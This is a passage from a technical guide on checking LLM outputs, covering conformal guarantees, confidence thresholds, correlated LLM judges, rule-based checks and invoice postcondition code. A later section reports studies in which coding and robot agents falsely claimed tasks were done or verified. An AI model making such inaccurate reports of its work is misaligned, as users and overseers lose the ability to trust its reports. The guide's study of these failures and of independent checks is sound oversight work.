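The guarantee assumes that the n labelled cases and the new one are *exchangeable*, meaning their joint probability is the same in any order. Independent draws from one unchanging source satisfy this. The guarantee holds because, ignoring ties, the new case's score is equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 scores. With 99 labelled invoices and α = 0.05, k is 95, so the new score has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95 of the 100.

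This probability is an average over possible labelled samples and new cases, so the answer for this particular invoice doesn't necessarily have a 95% chance of being in its set. All the misses could come from one supplier. A set such as {Harlow Paper, Harlow Print} can also meet the guarantee, but the company still wouldn't know whom to pay.

A payment program therefore needs a guarantee about the single answers it accepts. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives one of this form:

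$$P\big(E[R \mid s \geq \lambda] > \alpha\big) \leq \delta$$

Here R is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, s is the confidence score, and λ is the threshold chosen from the labelled data. The bound means that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the labelled sample, the average error among accepted answers is at or below α. Kotte assumes independent draws from the same distribution, which is slightly stronger than exchangeability.

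The guarantee can require a lot of labelled data. The simplest bound that Kotte uses adds a safety margin of √(ln(2/δ)/2m) to the error rate seen among m accepted examples. To certify 5% error with δ = 0.1, it needs 600 accepted examples even if none of them is wrong. A sharper bound that accounts for the variance needs 141.

*Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) points out that some conformal methods bound the probability that the system answers *and* is wrong, rather than the error rate among accepted answers. If a system accepts 500 of 1,000 inputs and gets 50 of those wrong, that probability is 5%, but 10% of the accepted answers are wrong.

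Kotte shows that when a generator's error rate μ exceeds the target error rate α, any method must abstain on at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of inputs to meet the target. For example, if the generator is wrong 20% of the time, the system must abstain on at least 15.8% of inputs to reach a 5% error rate, and it can achieve that minimum only if every answer it rejects is wrong.

Exchangeability is the assumption most likely to fail in use. New suppliers, a changed prompt or a new version of the model can break it. So can retrying until the confidence is high enough, if the company set the threshold on first tries. Kotte applied thresholds chosen on one dataset to another in 16 cases where the generator's error rate was above the target. In 14 of them, the error rate among accepted answers was also above the target. The guarantee also covers only errors as the labels define them. If the people who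 labelled the invoices never checked the supplier's name, a certified 5% error rate doesn't include wrong supplier names.

### When there is no reference answer

For many tasks, a program with no correct answer to compare with can still use something other than a confidence threshold, although developers sometimes defend thresholds on the grounds that it can't. *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study by the Singaporean bank OCBC, measured how many extracted fields a system could accept automatically if at most 10% of them could be wrong. On a set of real invoices, the system could accept 1.6% of the fields using one model's stated confidence and 0.1% using another's. Asking each model five times and measuring agreement did no better, because the models often repeated the same misreading.

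The bank's researchers then added other evidence: the image quality, the text found by separate character-recognition software, the field's usual position on similar documents, arithmetic rules, and a second model's reading. The share rose to 49.4%. In one case, a model had mistaken the time of printing for the invoice's issue date with a stated confidence of about 94%, while the combined score was 8%. The combined score is still a proxy for correctness, and up to a tenth of the accepted fields may be wrong, but it draws on much more than the model's stated confidence. Jin and colleagues needed correct answers for past documents to train the combined score.

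Other tasks, such as answering a trivia question with no source to consult, offer no outside evidence at the moment of decision. Confidence is then worth using if it separates right answers from wrong ones, but checking this requires a labelled sample. Without one, a developer can't rule out that a threshold of 0.9 filters out nothing, as with GPT-5.6-sol, or keeps mainly wrong answers, as with DeepSeek-R1. So the defence works only for a developer who had reference answers for similar cases, and even then it supports accepting a known average error rate, not treating each accepted answer as verified.

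Thresholds work well for deciding how thoroughly to review an output. In the study of Bengali land records, staff review every page, but the review is lighter when the confidence score for every field is at least 0.99. Only 19 of the 2,702 pages that got the lighter review were wrong, and 97.2% of all wrong pages went to full review. In a second task, confidence in the owners' details almost never reached 0.99, so nearly every record got a full review, and the model saved staff only the typing.

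A threshold can also determine when a model looks something up. Xie and colleagues had a model search for supporting text only when its confidence was low. On TriviaQA, this achieved 95% of the possible gain in accuracy with 58% of the searches. An unnecessary search does little harm, but the model still doesn't search when it is confident in a wrong answer.

If a company accepts high-confidence records without reviewing each one, a clerk can check a random sample of them. The clerk will catch only the errors in the sample, but the results show whether the accepted records still meet the target after a supplier changes its layout or the company changes its model. Checking only the low-confidence records would not show this.

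## Checks made by other models

A program can also ask another model whether an output is right. For the Harlow Paper invoice, it might send an LLM judge the scan and the generator's record, ask whether they match, and pay if the reply is yes. The predicate is then "the judge approves", which, like a confidence score, is a proxy for correctness. Its usefulness depends on how often the judge accepts correct outputs (t) and wrong ones (f).

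The generator can act as its own judge, which is called self-review. A program can also take the majority verdict of several judges, or have the generator do the task several times and keep the most common answer.

### Models that review their own work

The usual argument for self-review is that checking an answer is easier than producing it. That is true of finding prime factors but not of reading a smudged supplier name, because the only way to check "Harlow Print" against the scan is to read the smudge again.

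In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested self-review on questions about medical images. Six small open models answered the questions, and each then judged its own answers in a fresh conversation. On average, they accepted 71.0% of the wrong ones. To test whether the models were just lenient, the researchers had each one judge wrong answers from all six without being told which model had written them. After adjusting for each judge's leniency and for how convincing each model's errors were, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the judge had written it.

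Even when the models attempted the same questions again without seeing their wrong answers, they repeated the error 79.0% of the time. In a five-round loop of review and revision, they corrected 1.5% to 5.9% of the initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset. Medical images are an especially hard case. In a comparison of five models, false accepts were 22 to 34 percentage points more common on medical images than on general images.

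A model can find another model's work harder to check than its own. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three larger models marked individual steps in difficult maths solutions, and GPT-5 missed more errors in Gemini 2.5 Pro's solutions than in its own.

A different reviewer may still notice different things. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two reviews by the same model in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors, while one such review plus one by another company's model found 56.7%. The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheap outside reviewer, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work. The study is small, and Song had to discard one set of reviews because nobody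 could confirm that a model had written them.

### The argument for a panel of judges

If one more judge helps, several more ought to help further. The argument goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785:

1. Each judge is right more often than not.
2. The judges' errors are independent, so one judge's mistake doesn't make another's more likely.
3. Therefore a majority is right more often than a single judge, and a large enough majority is nearly always right.

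If each judge model is right 80% of the time and the judges' errors are independent, a majority vote of three is right 89.6% of the time and a majority vote of nine 98.0%. Nine judges reach a wrong verdict only when at least five err together, which is then rare. If all nine make the same mistakes, the majority is right 80% of the time, the same as one judge.

Kohli (2026) measured how independent such judges are in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven developers, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. Given each model's accuracy and the difficulty of the items, the majority verdict of independent judges would have been correct about 94% of the time. The nine models'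 majority verdict was correct 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was correct 71.8% of the time.

A formula from survey statistics converts the correlation into a number of independent votes. With k judges and an average correlation of φ between the errors of any two, the panel is worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\varphi}$$

votes. Kohli found φ = 0.391, so nine judges were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. As k grows, the formula approaches 1/φ, so even a thousand judges this correlated would be worth no more than 2.6.

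Unanimous verdicts were also much weaker evidence than they appeared. All nine judges agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 29 of them, an error rate of 9.1%. If the judges' errors had been independent, the rate would have been about 0.02%.

People disagree about many of these sentence pairs, so some of the "errors" may just be minority readings. Even on the pairs where at least 80% of the people agreed, though, the panel was worth only 2.7 votes. Kohli found the same pattern when the judges had to pick the better of two replies. The panel was right 92.7% of the time and its best member 95.5%, although identifying the best member requires labelled examples. It is not yet known whether judges of longer written work or of code are equally correlated.

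Choosing judges from different companies helped only a little. The average correlation was about 0.44 for two judges from the same developer and 0.39 for two from different developers. The most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.60), came from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the third expected from random choice. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, so better judges may well be less independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports correlated errors even between LLM judges and a different kind of grading model.

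Kim and colleagues also show how shared errors lead to false accepts. They graded other models against one model's answers. The grading model accepted a wrong answer whenever it had made the same mistake, which inflated the scores of models weaker than itself. It also rejected right answers to questions it had got wrong, which lowered the scores of stronger models.

### When more votes make a pass worth less

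For a vote among judge models to stop wrong outputs, the judges must usually be right about those outputs, not just about outputs overall. Suppose 80% of invoice records are correct and every judge approves everything. Each judge is right 80% of the time, but the vote will never stop a wrong record, however many judges there are.

Iyengar, whose formula for retries appeared earlier, models this by giving each output its own probability q that a single call to a judge will accept it. For a given output, the calls are independent. A majority vote then amplifies the more likely verdict. An output with q = 0.75 passes a majority vote of nine calls 95% of the time, while one with q = 0.05 almost never does. With enough calls, outputs with q above one half almost always pass and those with q below it almost always fail.

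Let t_k and f_k be the shares of correct and wrong outputs that a majority of k calls accepts. Iyengar proves that k calls lower the precision of a pass, compared with one call, exactly when

$$\frac{f_k}{f_1} > \frac{t_k}{t_1}$$

In words, voting does harm when it increases the acceptance of wrong outputs by a larger factor than that of correct ones.

Iyengar's numerical example can be applied to invoices. Suppose 60% of the wrong records name a plausible but incorrect supplier, and each call to the checking model accepts these with probability 0.75. The other 40% contain totals that don't add up, and each call accepts these with probability 0.05. A single call then accepts 47% of wrong records, but a majority vote over many calls accepts about 60%, because it accepts almost every record with an incorrect supplier.

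The effect on precision depends on how judges treat the correct records. If judges always accept 90% of them and always reject the rest, voting doesn't change which correct records pass, and precision falls from 56% to 50%. If each correct record instead has q = 0.6, a large vote accepts them all, and precision rises from 46% to 53% even though more wrong records also pass.

Iyengar then tested the condition on eight real LLM judges, sending each call to one of them at random. The judges assessed Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's answers to maths problems from MATH-500 and graduate-level science questions from GPQA. On MATH-500, at least six of the eight judges accepted a third of the 11,015 wrong answers.

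| MATH-500 | One call | Majority of nine calls |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 93.1% | 95.5% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 50.7% | 53.4% |

A pass multiplies the odds that an answer is right by t/f, which fell from 1.84 to 1.79. Making the calls independent would not have been enough to stop the wrong answers, because a single call was slightly more likely to accept a wrong answer than to reject it. Nine independent calls with these averages would accept about 52% of wrong answers and nearly all the correct ones.

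Pooled figures can mislead when problems differ in difficulty, so Iyengar also applied the condition to each problem separately. Nine calls lowered precision on 61% of the problems, but the average precision stayed at about 72%. When a program sampled several answers and used one that passed, the extra calls changed its success rate by between −0.3 and +0.1 percentage points.

The same procedure worked on GPQA. With nine calls instead of one, it accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers and 7% more correct ones. The success rate rose by 1.2 points with 4 sampled answers, 3.3 with 16 and 4.8 with 64. A developer would have needed labelled answers to tell which of the two cases applied.

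### Votes among the generator's own answers

Instead of using judges, a program can sample several answers from the generator and take the most common one. This works when the model gives the right answer more often than any other. Suppose the generator reads a smudged name correctly as Harlow Paper 40% of the time and incorrectly as Harlow Print 60% of the time. The majority is then right 35% of the time with three readings and only 15% with 25, because more readings make it more likely that the program picks the model's most frequent answer.

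Iyengar's plot for the MATH benchmark shows the effect on a large scale. As noted earlier, Llama-3-8B-Instruct eventually gave at least one right answer on 98% of the problems. Majority voting stays near 43% correct however many answers the model gives, so on more than half of the problems the model can produce the right answer but the vote picks a wrong one.

### Judgements on which experts differ

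Many of the outputs that developers send to LLM judges don't have a definite right answer, as a maths problem does, and even experts disagree about some of them. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to score research proposals that a model had written. The researchers' initial preferences agreed an estimated 53% of the time. After they discussed their differences in pairs, the preferences they were strongly confident in agreed 68% of the time. Some of the disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because someone had misread the proposal.

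Baig and colleagues then kept 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five, and estimated that a human researcher would agree with the recorded preference 77% of the time. The best model they tested, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. Almost all the models were within two standard deviations of chance, though with so few pairs each figure is uncertain by about ten percentage points.

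Even the 77% applies only to pairs selected because the experts were confident and saw a large gap. For a typical pair of proposals, there may be no settled preference for a judge to match. A developer who wants to use an LLM judge on such a task must first decide whose opinions count as correct, then measure the judge against them. Agreement among several LLM judges can't replace that measurement, because the models may agree with each other but not with the experts.

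### Giving a judge something to check against

A judge model's verdict is more informative when the judge has evidence the generator lacked, such as the purchase order for a smudged invoice. The judge is also less likely to make the same errors as the generator, provided the evidence is correct and covers the point being checked.

A model can reach a verdict without using the evidence it was given. Jin, Zhao and colleagues replaced each medical image with a similar one from the same dataset and asked for the verdict again. The models still accepted 66.4% of the wrong answers they had accepted before, and 70.4% of the right ones. A developer can run the same test on invoices by giving the judge a purchase order for a different supplier. If the judge still approves the record, it probably isn't using the order.

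Narrower questions can help too. "Is this record correct?" invites the judge to repeat the whole task, whereas "Is the second letter of the second word an *a* or an *r*?" separates Harlow Paper from Harlow Print. Jin, Zhao and colleagues tried a version of this on answers the models had already accepted:

1. The model answers the question again without seeing its earlier answer.
2. If the two answers differ, it writes a question about the smallest visible difference between them.
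3. A fresh copy of the model looks at the image and answers that question, without seeing either of the original answers.
4. A fixed rule keeps or withdraws the approval according to the observation.

The procedure withdrew approval from 23.9% of the false accepts, but also from 12.1% of the true ones. It can catch an error only when the two attempts disagree, so it misses any error that the model makes both times.

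In *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026), the generator breaks its argument into three to five small claims, and the judge challenges whichever looks weakest. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered questions from GPQA Diamond, a hard subset of GPQA, with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge. Haiku accepted 77% of the answers without any change by Sonnet, and 84.2% of these were right, about 30 percentage points more than among the rest. Challenging a small claim is useful only if the judge knows enough to recognise a bad reply. On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set of expert questions, the accuracy gap between accepted and rejected answers disappeared or even reversed for weaker pairs of models.

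### Letting explicit rules decide

For some tasks, a developer can take the verdict away from the model altogether. The model translates text into facts, and ordinary code applies written rules to them. Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *RVLLM*, built a system of this kind, RvLLM, and tried it on the regulations of Singapore's metro. One regulation forbids chewing gum on railway premises, which becomes the rule

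$$\text{InRailway}(x) \Rightarrow \neg\,\text{ChewGum}(x)$$

Each term comes with a description in plain English. In one story, Alex is chewing gum on a crowded train when a jolt sends the gum onto a stranger's shirt. The model lists the people and marks each term true, false or unknown for each person. Alex is on railway premises and is chewing gum, which contradicts the rule, so the code reports a violation. The stranger is also on the premises, but the model marks chewing gum as unknown for the stranger, so the code finds no contradiction.

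A researcher spent three days turning 31 of the 53 regulations into rules. Zhang and colleagues then tested detection on 304 short scenarios, 280 of which contained a violation. GPT-4.1 on its own found 57.7% of the violations. When a report from either GPT-4.1 or RvLLM counted as a detection, the figure rose to 81.1%. Adding a second detector in this way can never lower the detection rate, so the false alarms matter as much as the gain. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, detections rose from 37.0% to 87.2%, but the share of harmless scenarios that passed fell from 100% to 82.6%, which means about four of the 24 were wrongly flagged.

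Given the same facts, the code always returns the same verdict, and anyone can read its rules. Errors now come from the model's translation of the text into facts or from the rules themselves. In another experiment, RvLLM checked worked solutions to school problems on inequalities, using rules for three common kinds of mistake. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, had solved 23 of the problems incorrectly. Eight of those solutions contained none of the three mistakes, so the rules could not have caught them. With the same rules, RvLLM caught 12 of the other 15 when DeepSeek-V3 translated the solutions into facts, but only 5 when the smaller Qwen 2.5 32B did.

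An invoice program could use the same split by having a model read the supplier's name from the page and code compare it with the purchase order. The comparison is exact, but if the model misreads "Harlow Print" as "Harlow Paper", the invoice will pass against an order to Harlow Paper. If the model marks the name as unknown, the code has nothing to compare and reports no error, so the program should send that invoice to a clerk rather than pass it.

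## How to write a useful postcondition

Comparing a supplier's name with a purchase order takes one line of code. It is harder to notice in advance that the name needs checking and to know what to compare it with. Ordinary software tests pose the same problem, and in both cases it helps to start from specific wrong results and then look for a condition that each one would violate.

### Six steps

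1. Write down who or what uses the output, and what a wrong one would cause.
2. State what the step must achieve before reading any checks the program already has.
3. List concrete wrong outputs.
4. For each one, find the cheapest evidence that separates it from a right output.
5. Turn the evidence into a condition. Keep it only if it prevents a failure on the list, refuses no legitimate output and does not follow from the other conditions.
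6. Decide what the program does when the condition is false, and what it does when the check itself cannot run.

Steps 2, 3 and 5 follow the procedure Weng and colleagues used to work out which conditions each of their 496 model calls needed.

The user of an output is often another piece of software. Weng and colleagues traced 917 outputs and found that 48% determined what the program did next or ran as code. They found that 71% went only to the program or to other models, so nobody saw them before they took effect. All nine weaknesses they rated critical were in places where a reply determined what the program did next, ran as code or became program data, so those are the outputs to write conditions for first. In the invoice example, payment software uses the supplier and the total, and a scheduler uses the due date. If the supplier is wrong, the money goes to the wrong company. If the dates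 are swapped, the scheduler treats the Harlow Paper invoice as due on 3 March instead of 2 April, and the invoice is paid a month early.

Existing checks are a poor starting point because someone who reads them first tends to overlook whatever their author overlooked. Weng and colleagues therefore had one AI agent describe the purpose of each call and a second derive the necessary conditions from that description without seeing the code. A third listed the conditions the code enforced, and human reviewers checked the work. The code fully enforced only 28% of the postconditions the calls needed, and 20% were missing altogether.

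Every sentence in the description had to stay true even if the developers replaced the prompt format, the schema, the parser and the fallback. "The total is a JSON number" fails this test. "The company pays whoever sent the invoice the amount it asks for" passes, and it brings to mind errors that no schema covers.

Examples of wrong outputs are most useful when they contain actual values, because a condition can be run against a record with lines of 75.50, tax of 15.10 and a total of 90.60, but not against a description like "the model invents an amount". Weng and colleagues' agent looked for calls that should not have happened, replies that do a different task, broken formats, wrong content and harmful effects. For the invoice program, that search might find a delivery note scanned by mistake, a summary instead of a record, the total returned as text, the record with a missing line, and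 a payment to an account number that a fraudster added to the page. A check before the call is the best way to stop the delivery note, since there is no reason to ask for a record.

Three more wrong records belong on the list:

- The generator misreads the second line as 33.50 and gets everything else right.
- It lists the tax as a fourth item, so the lines add up to 120.00, the tax is 0.00 and the total is 120.00.
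- It drops the last line and copies the correct tax, but adds up the total itself, which gives 75.50 + 20.00 = 95.50.

You can find the evidence for step 4 by comparing the right record with the wrong one and asking what you would need to check to tell which is right. As in the earlier examples, the record itself may be enough, or you may need the page or an outside document such as the purchase order.

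The rules in step 5 eliminate many conditions that look sensible. "The total is greater than zero" rejects the credit notes that suppliers send after a return, because those have negative totals. "There is at least one line" adds nothing if the lines and tax must already add up to the printed total, because with no lines the tax alone would have to equal that total.

For step 6, *Semantic Integrity Constraints* (Lee, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for databases whose queries call language models, puts the response to a failure next to the condition. In one example, a query summarises patients' medical histories and forbids test results in the summary. The developer adds `RETRY 1 CONTINUE ON FAIL`, so if a summary breaks the rule, the system tries once more and uses the new summary even if it also breaks the rule. `IGNORE` would instead leave that patient out of the rest of the query,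 and `ABORT` would cancel the query.

Those settings apply when a condition is false. A check can also break, for example because the purchase-order system is down. It *fails open* if the program then lets the output through, and *fails closed* if the program blocks it. Checks in a payment program should fail closed. The program should also log "could not check" separately from "wrong", because asking the generator for another record won't fix the outage.

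### Kinds of condition

Checking an output against an *allowed set or range* needs only the output and a list or limit fixed in advance. TradingAgents, an open-source program for financial analysis, tells its model to choose at most eight market indicators by their exact names, but its code checks only that the reply contains a tool call. Weng and colleagues found 268 rules about form that existed only in prompts, though code could have tested them. Of the 1,950 postconditions they found in code, only 114 checked against a list or range.

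*Reconciliation* tests whether figures that should agree do agree. *Information Extraction From Fiscal Documents Using LLMs* (2025) points out that fiscal documents suit this check well because their columns must add up to reported totals at several levels. But a total helps verify the lines only if the generator read it from the page. If the generator added up the lines itself, the total will match them even when some are wrong or missing, so a high pass rate can be weak evidence of accuracy. *Invoice Information Extraction* (2025) reports that the LlamaExtractor tool got 94% of fields right and passed 93% of its consistency checks, but those figures don't show how many of the invoices that passed were right.

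*Comparison with the source text* checks whether the extracted value appears in the original document. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) treats a value that appears nowhere in the source as the strongest sign of invention. It also checks for a nearby label such as "Total:", because the same figure can appear on the page with a different meaning. On the Harlow Paper invoice, a plain search would accept 100.00 as the total if the page prints that figure as the subtotal.

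Lee and colleagues propose checking extracted text with a word-for-word search of the source, and checking summaries with a model's judgement, because summaries rarely repeat the source exactly. They describe the word-for-word search as completely reliable, which is true only for checking whether the text occurs in the source. If a query asks for the lab results from a patient's latest admission and the model copies those from an earlier one, the search still succeeds because the text is in the record.

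*Independent recomputation* derives the answer from the input a second time, using a different method. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reported a rise in pending to-do items from 6 to 14. It had created four new files, so a program that counted the files would have found 10. For the invoice, if the purchase order gives 30-day payment terms, code can compute the due date as 2 April, 30 days after 3 March. Asking the same model again is a weak substitute because models often repeat their errors, as the medical-image experiments showed.

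A *round trip* converts the output back into the form of the input. If the page has "3 March 2026" and the record has 2026-03-03, code can rewrite the record's date in the page's style and search the page for it. This misses any error that the return conversion undoes. For example, 03/04/2026 means 4 March to an American reader and 3 April to a British one, but either date converts back to 03/04/2026 if the code uses the same convention in both directions.

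Checking a *metamorphic relation*, the rule about changed inputs described earlier, usually requires a second model call. The program could submit the invoice again with its lines in reverse order and check that the total stays the same. A generator that always drops the last line would drop the 40.00 instead of the 24.50, and its total would change from 90.60 to 72.00. If it drops the 24.50 because of a smudge, it will probably do so both times, and the totals will match.

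The remaining kind, *inspection of the resulting state*, matters most for agents, which change things and then report on what they have done.

### Checking the result instead of the report

Yang and colleagues examined 435 work reports from real sessions with coding agents and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. Many of these claims accompanied real work. In one case the agent had to update a pull request, which is a proposed change to shared code. It merged the changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". But it had uploaded to the wrong place, and the pull request still showed conflicts. In another case an agent reported that its fix was live and healthy, but the health check had succeeded on the previous version of the software.

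The postcondition for the pull request needed to check what the user had asked for, which was that the pull request contains the new merge and has no conflicts. "The tests pass" and "the upload succeeded" were both true, but neither established this. For a payment agent, the equivalent postcondition checks that the bank's ledger shows one payment of 120.00 to Harlow Paper's account, regardless of what the agent reports.

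Success at each step doesn't guarantee success at the task. *RUIBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate robots, found that Claude Code claimed completion in 82.1% of the episodes it failed, and Codex in 70.9%. Telling the agent which of its actions had failed reduced false claims only from 87.5% to 81.2% of failed episodes. Automatic retries reduced them to 75.0% but didn't raise the success rate. The final camera images often contained enough evidence to detect the failure. On 23 tasks, a fresh model that saw only those images recognised 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's.

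*StateAct* (2026), a system for agents that use computers, builds on this idea. When the agent says it has finished, a separate checker receives only the original instruction and access to the machine. The checker never sees the agent's messages or plan, so they cannot influence its verdict. It must find the file or record the user asked for, and it rejects evidence that exists only in a side file the agent created. After a rejection, the agent gets up to three rounds to fix the problem.

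An inspection still needs the right criterion, and agents often have to invent their own. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) reviewed 45 failed runs by agents that could not see the official acceptance test. In 35 of these runs, the agent ended with a final report, and each time it said it had verified every requirement. One agent compared a frame of its circuit's output with a different frame from its own reference model, found no difference, and took this as proof that the output was exact to the pixel.

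If a repair has to last, the postcondition should also require it to hold for some period rather than at a single moment. In an experiment in *Incident-Arena* (2026), agents had to repair a database while a hidden process reintroduced the fault about once a second. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported the fault as resolved after making a test write that happened to succeed before the fault returned. The benchmark's own checks of the outcome failed all 11.

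Inspecting the state does not test whether the agent's report is true. *EnvOpt* (2026) describes two agents that both failed to deliver some audio clips. One apologised and the other claimed to have delivered them, but an automatic checker gave both full marks because it looked only at the final state. If a person or another agent will rely on the report, its claims need a separate check.

### Postconditions for the invoice

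Checking that the invoice's lines and tax add up to the total misses the dropped line when the sums have been reduced to match. The code below also uses evidence from the page and the purchase order.

```
def check_invoice(r, page, order):
    require("form",     matches_schema(r))
    require("dates",    r.date <= r.due)
    require("sums",     sum(r.lines) + r.tax == r.total)
    require("tax",      r.tax == amount_beside(page, "Tax"))
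    require("total",    r.total == amount_beside(page, "Total"))
    require("supplier", r.supplier == order.supplier)
```

Here `r` is the record, and `page` is the text that separate character-recognition software read from the scan. The function `amount_beside` returns the figure printed next to a label, or nothing if it can't find exactly one. If a condition is false, `require` stops and reports the condition's name. The program stores amounts as exact decimals because binary fractions can make a correct sum differ slightly from the total.

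The table shows which conditions each wrong record breaks. If "form" fails, the program stops, because the other conditions need fields of the right types. For the remaining records, the table lists every condition that would fail if the program kept checking after the first failure.

| Wrong record | Sums | Other conditions that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Total is the text "120.00" | not reached | form |
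| Total is 102.00 | fails | total |
| Dates swapped | passes | dates |
| Last line missing, tax and total shrunk to match | passes | tax, total |
| Last line missing, tax correct, total 95.50 | passes | total |
| Supplier is Harlow Print | passes | supplier |
| Second line is 33.50 | fails | none |
| Tax listed as a fourth item | passes | tax |

Each of the five conditions after "form" catches at least one of these records that no other condition catches, so none is redundant. The form condition is also needed because the others rely on it.

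The tax condition replaces the first section's rule that tax must be 20% of the sum of the lines. Both catch tax listed as an item, but the older rule also rejects correct records from any supplier that sells some goods at another tax rate. Comparing the tax with the printed figure works for any tax rate and needs no allowance for rounding.

The sums condition has a similar weakness, because it rejects an invoice with a discount or delivery charge outside the item lines. Adding a field for such adjustments and including it in the sum fixes this. The condition also rejects an accurate copy of an invoice that the supplier added up wrongly, but the company probably wants a clerk to see such an invoice before paying it.

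The program can respond differently to different failed conditions. If the total is text, the program can convert it to a number and run the checks again. If the total doesn't match the page, the program could retry once, without telling the generator which figure to produce. If the supplier doesn't match the purchase order, the invoice should go straight to a clerk, because the error may be in the order. If `amount_beside` finds nothing, the condition is false and the invoice goes to a clerk too. This handles a common kind of incomplete scan, in which the total was on the missing second page.

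### What these conditions let through

Errors in two misread lines can cancel out. If the generator reads 40.00 as 42.00 and 35.50 as 33.50, the lines still add up to 100.00 and every condition holds. The company pays the right amount, but its accounts show the wrong prices. Whether to add a condition for this depends on step 1. If nobody uses the individual lines, it isn't needed.

A due date misread as 12 April passes because it is still later than 3 March. Computing the due date from the payment terms would catch both this error and the swapped dates, so the "dates" condition could be removed. But this works only if every order states its terms and suppliers follow them.

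Whether the supplier condition catches a wrong supplier depends on how the program finds the purchase order. Suppose the generator wrongly enters Harlow Print in the record, and the program searches for open orders under that name. If Harlow Print also has an open order, the program fetches it and confirms that the names match. The program should instead find the order without using the supplier's name from the record, for example by an order number that the character-recognition software reads from the page.

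None of the six conditions prevents a second payment when a clerk scans the same invoice twice. That rule fits well in the payments database, which can refuse any second entry with the same supplier and invoice number, whichever program tries to write it. *When the Application Layer Is Disposable* (2026) argues for keeping such rules in the database now that models write so much of the code around it. In 60 trials where a model wrote database commands without being told the rules, none of the commands included any check, even for duplicate identifiers. When the model was told the rules, it added more checks, but its code became much longer and more varied. For one rule, the average command grew from 16 words to 153, and each version had to implement the rule correctly on its own.

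Hemmer, Coustaty and colleagues (2025) report the closest measurement to the invoice example in *Neurosymbolic Information Extraction from Transactional Documents*. They extracted data from two sets of receipts, CORD and SROIE, and applied three checks. The reply had to fit the schema, every value had to appear word for word in the text from the character-recognition software, and the figures had to reconcile to within 0.5%. They generated the replies with Ministral-8B, a small model they had trained on correct examples, and counted a receipt as correct only if every field was correct.

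| | CORD | SROIE |
|---|---|---|
| Right before any check | 74.0% | 16.9% |
| Passed all three checks | 85.0% | 46.4% |
| Right among those that passed | 83.5% | 25.3% |

These figures imply that on CORD the checks passed about 96% of the correct extractions and 54% of the wrong ones. On SROIE, where receipts have more complicated taxes and more surrounding text, they passed about 69% of the correct extractions and 42% of the wrong ones. The word-for-word search alone rejected nearly three in ten of the correct extractions on SROIE, which was most of those lost. That check can reject a correct value when the recognition software misreads it or puts the words in a different order.

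Wrong extractions passed partly because Hemmer and colleagues filled in missing fields from the others where possible, then tested only the equations whose fields all had values. If a model extracted the lines but left out the totals, the totals would be computed from those lines and would automatically agree with them. A model that tried to extract more fields had more chances to fail. The invoice code avoids this by requiring every field and comparing the tax and total with the page.

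Their arithmetic rules also rejected some receipts that a person had labelled correctly (3.5% on CORD and 4.5% on SROIE). The most common cause was confusion between commas and full stops in numbers. Other rejected receipts gave a discount only as a percentage, had lost figures at a torn or faded edge, or contained the shop's own mistakes.

### Conditions from developers' prompts

When a model does something wrong, developers often add an instruction to the prompt, so the prompt's history is a partial list of wrong outputs. *SPADE* (Shankar, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that turns these edits into checks. In the paper's running example, a developer asks a model to explain why a user might like a film. A later version of the prompt limits the explanation to 100 words, and another forbids any mention of the user's race. GPT-4 proposes criteria based on each edit, then writes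 Python functions to test them. Some of these functions send a yes-or-no question to another model.

LangChain, which makes tools for building LLM programs, released this part of SPADE in November 2023, and people ran it on more than 2,000 prompts. Some of the functions GPT-4 wrote were poor. For example, to check that a reply followed the instruction to avoid unrelated ideas, they searched it for phrases such as "unrelated".

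SPADE therefore selected among the candidates using about 75 outputs per program, each labelled good or bad. A developer cannot judge the candidates one at a time, because false rejects accumulate. If R(A) is the share of good outputs that at least one check in the set A refuses, then

$$\max_{j \in A} R(\{j\}) \;\leq\; R(A) \;\leq\; \sum_{j \in A} R(\{j\})$$

For a program that suggested outfits, 67 of the checks each rejected no more than 25% of the good outputs, but together they rejected 88%. SPADE kept 40 of them, which together rejected 22% of the good outputs, but the share of bad outputs caught also fell, from 97% to 62%. Across nine programs, SPADE's selection reduced the average share of good outputs rejected from 32% to 10%. These results would probably be somewhat worse on new outputs, because SPADE chose the checks and measured them on the same labelled outputs.

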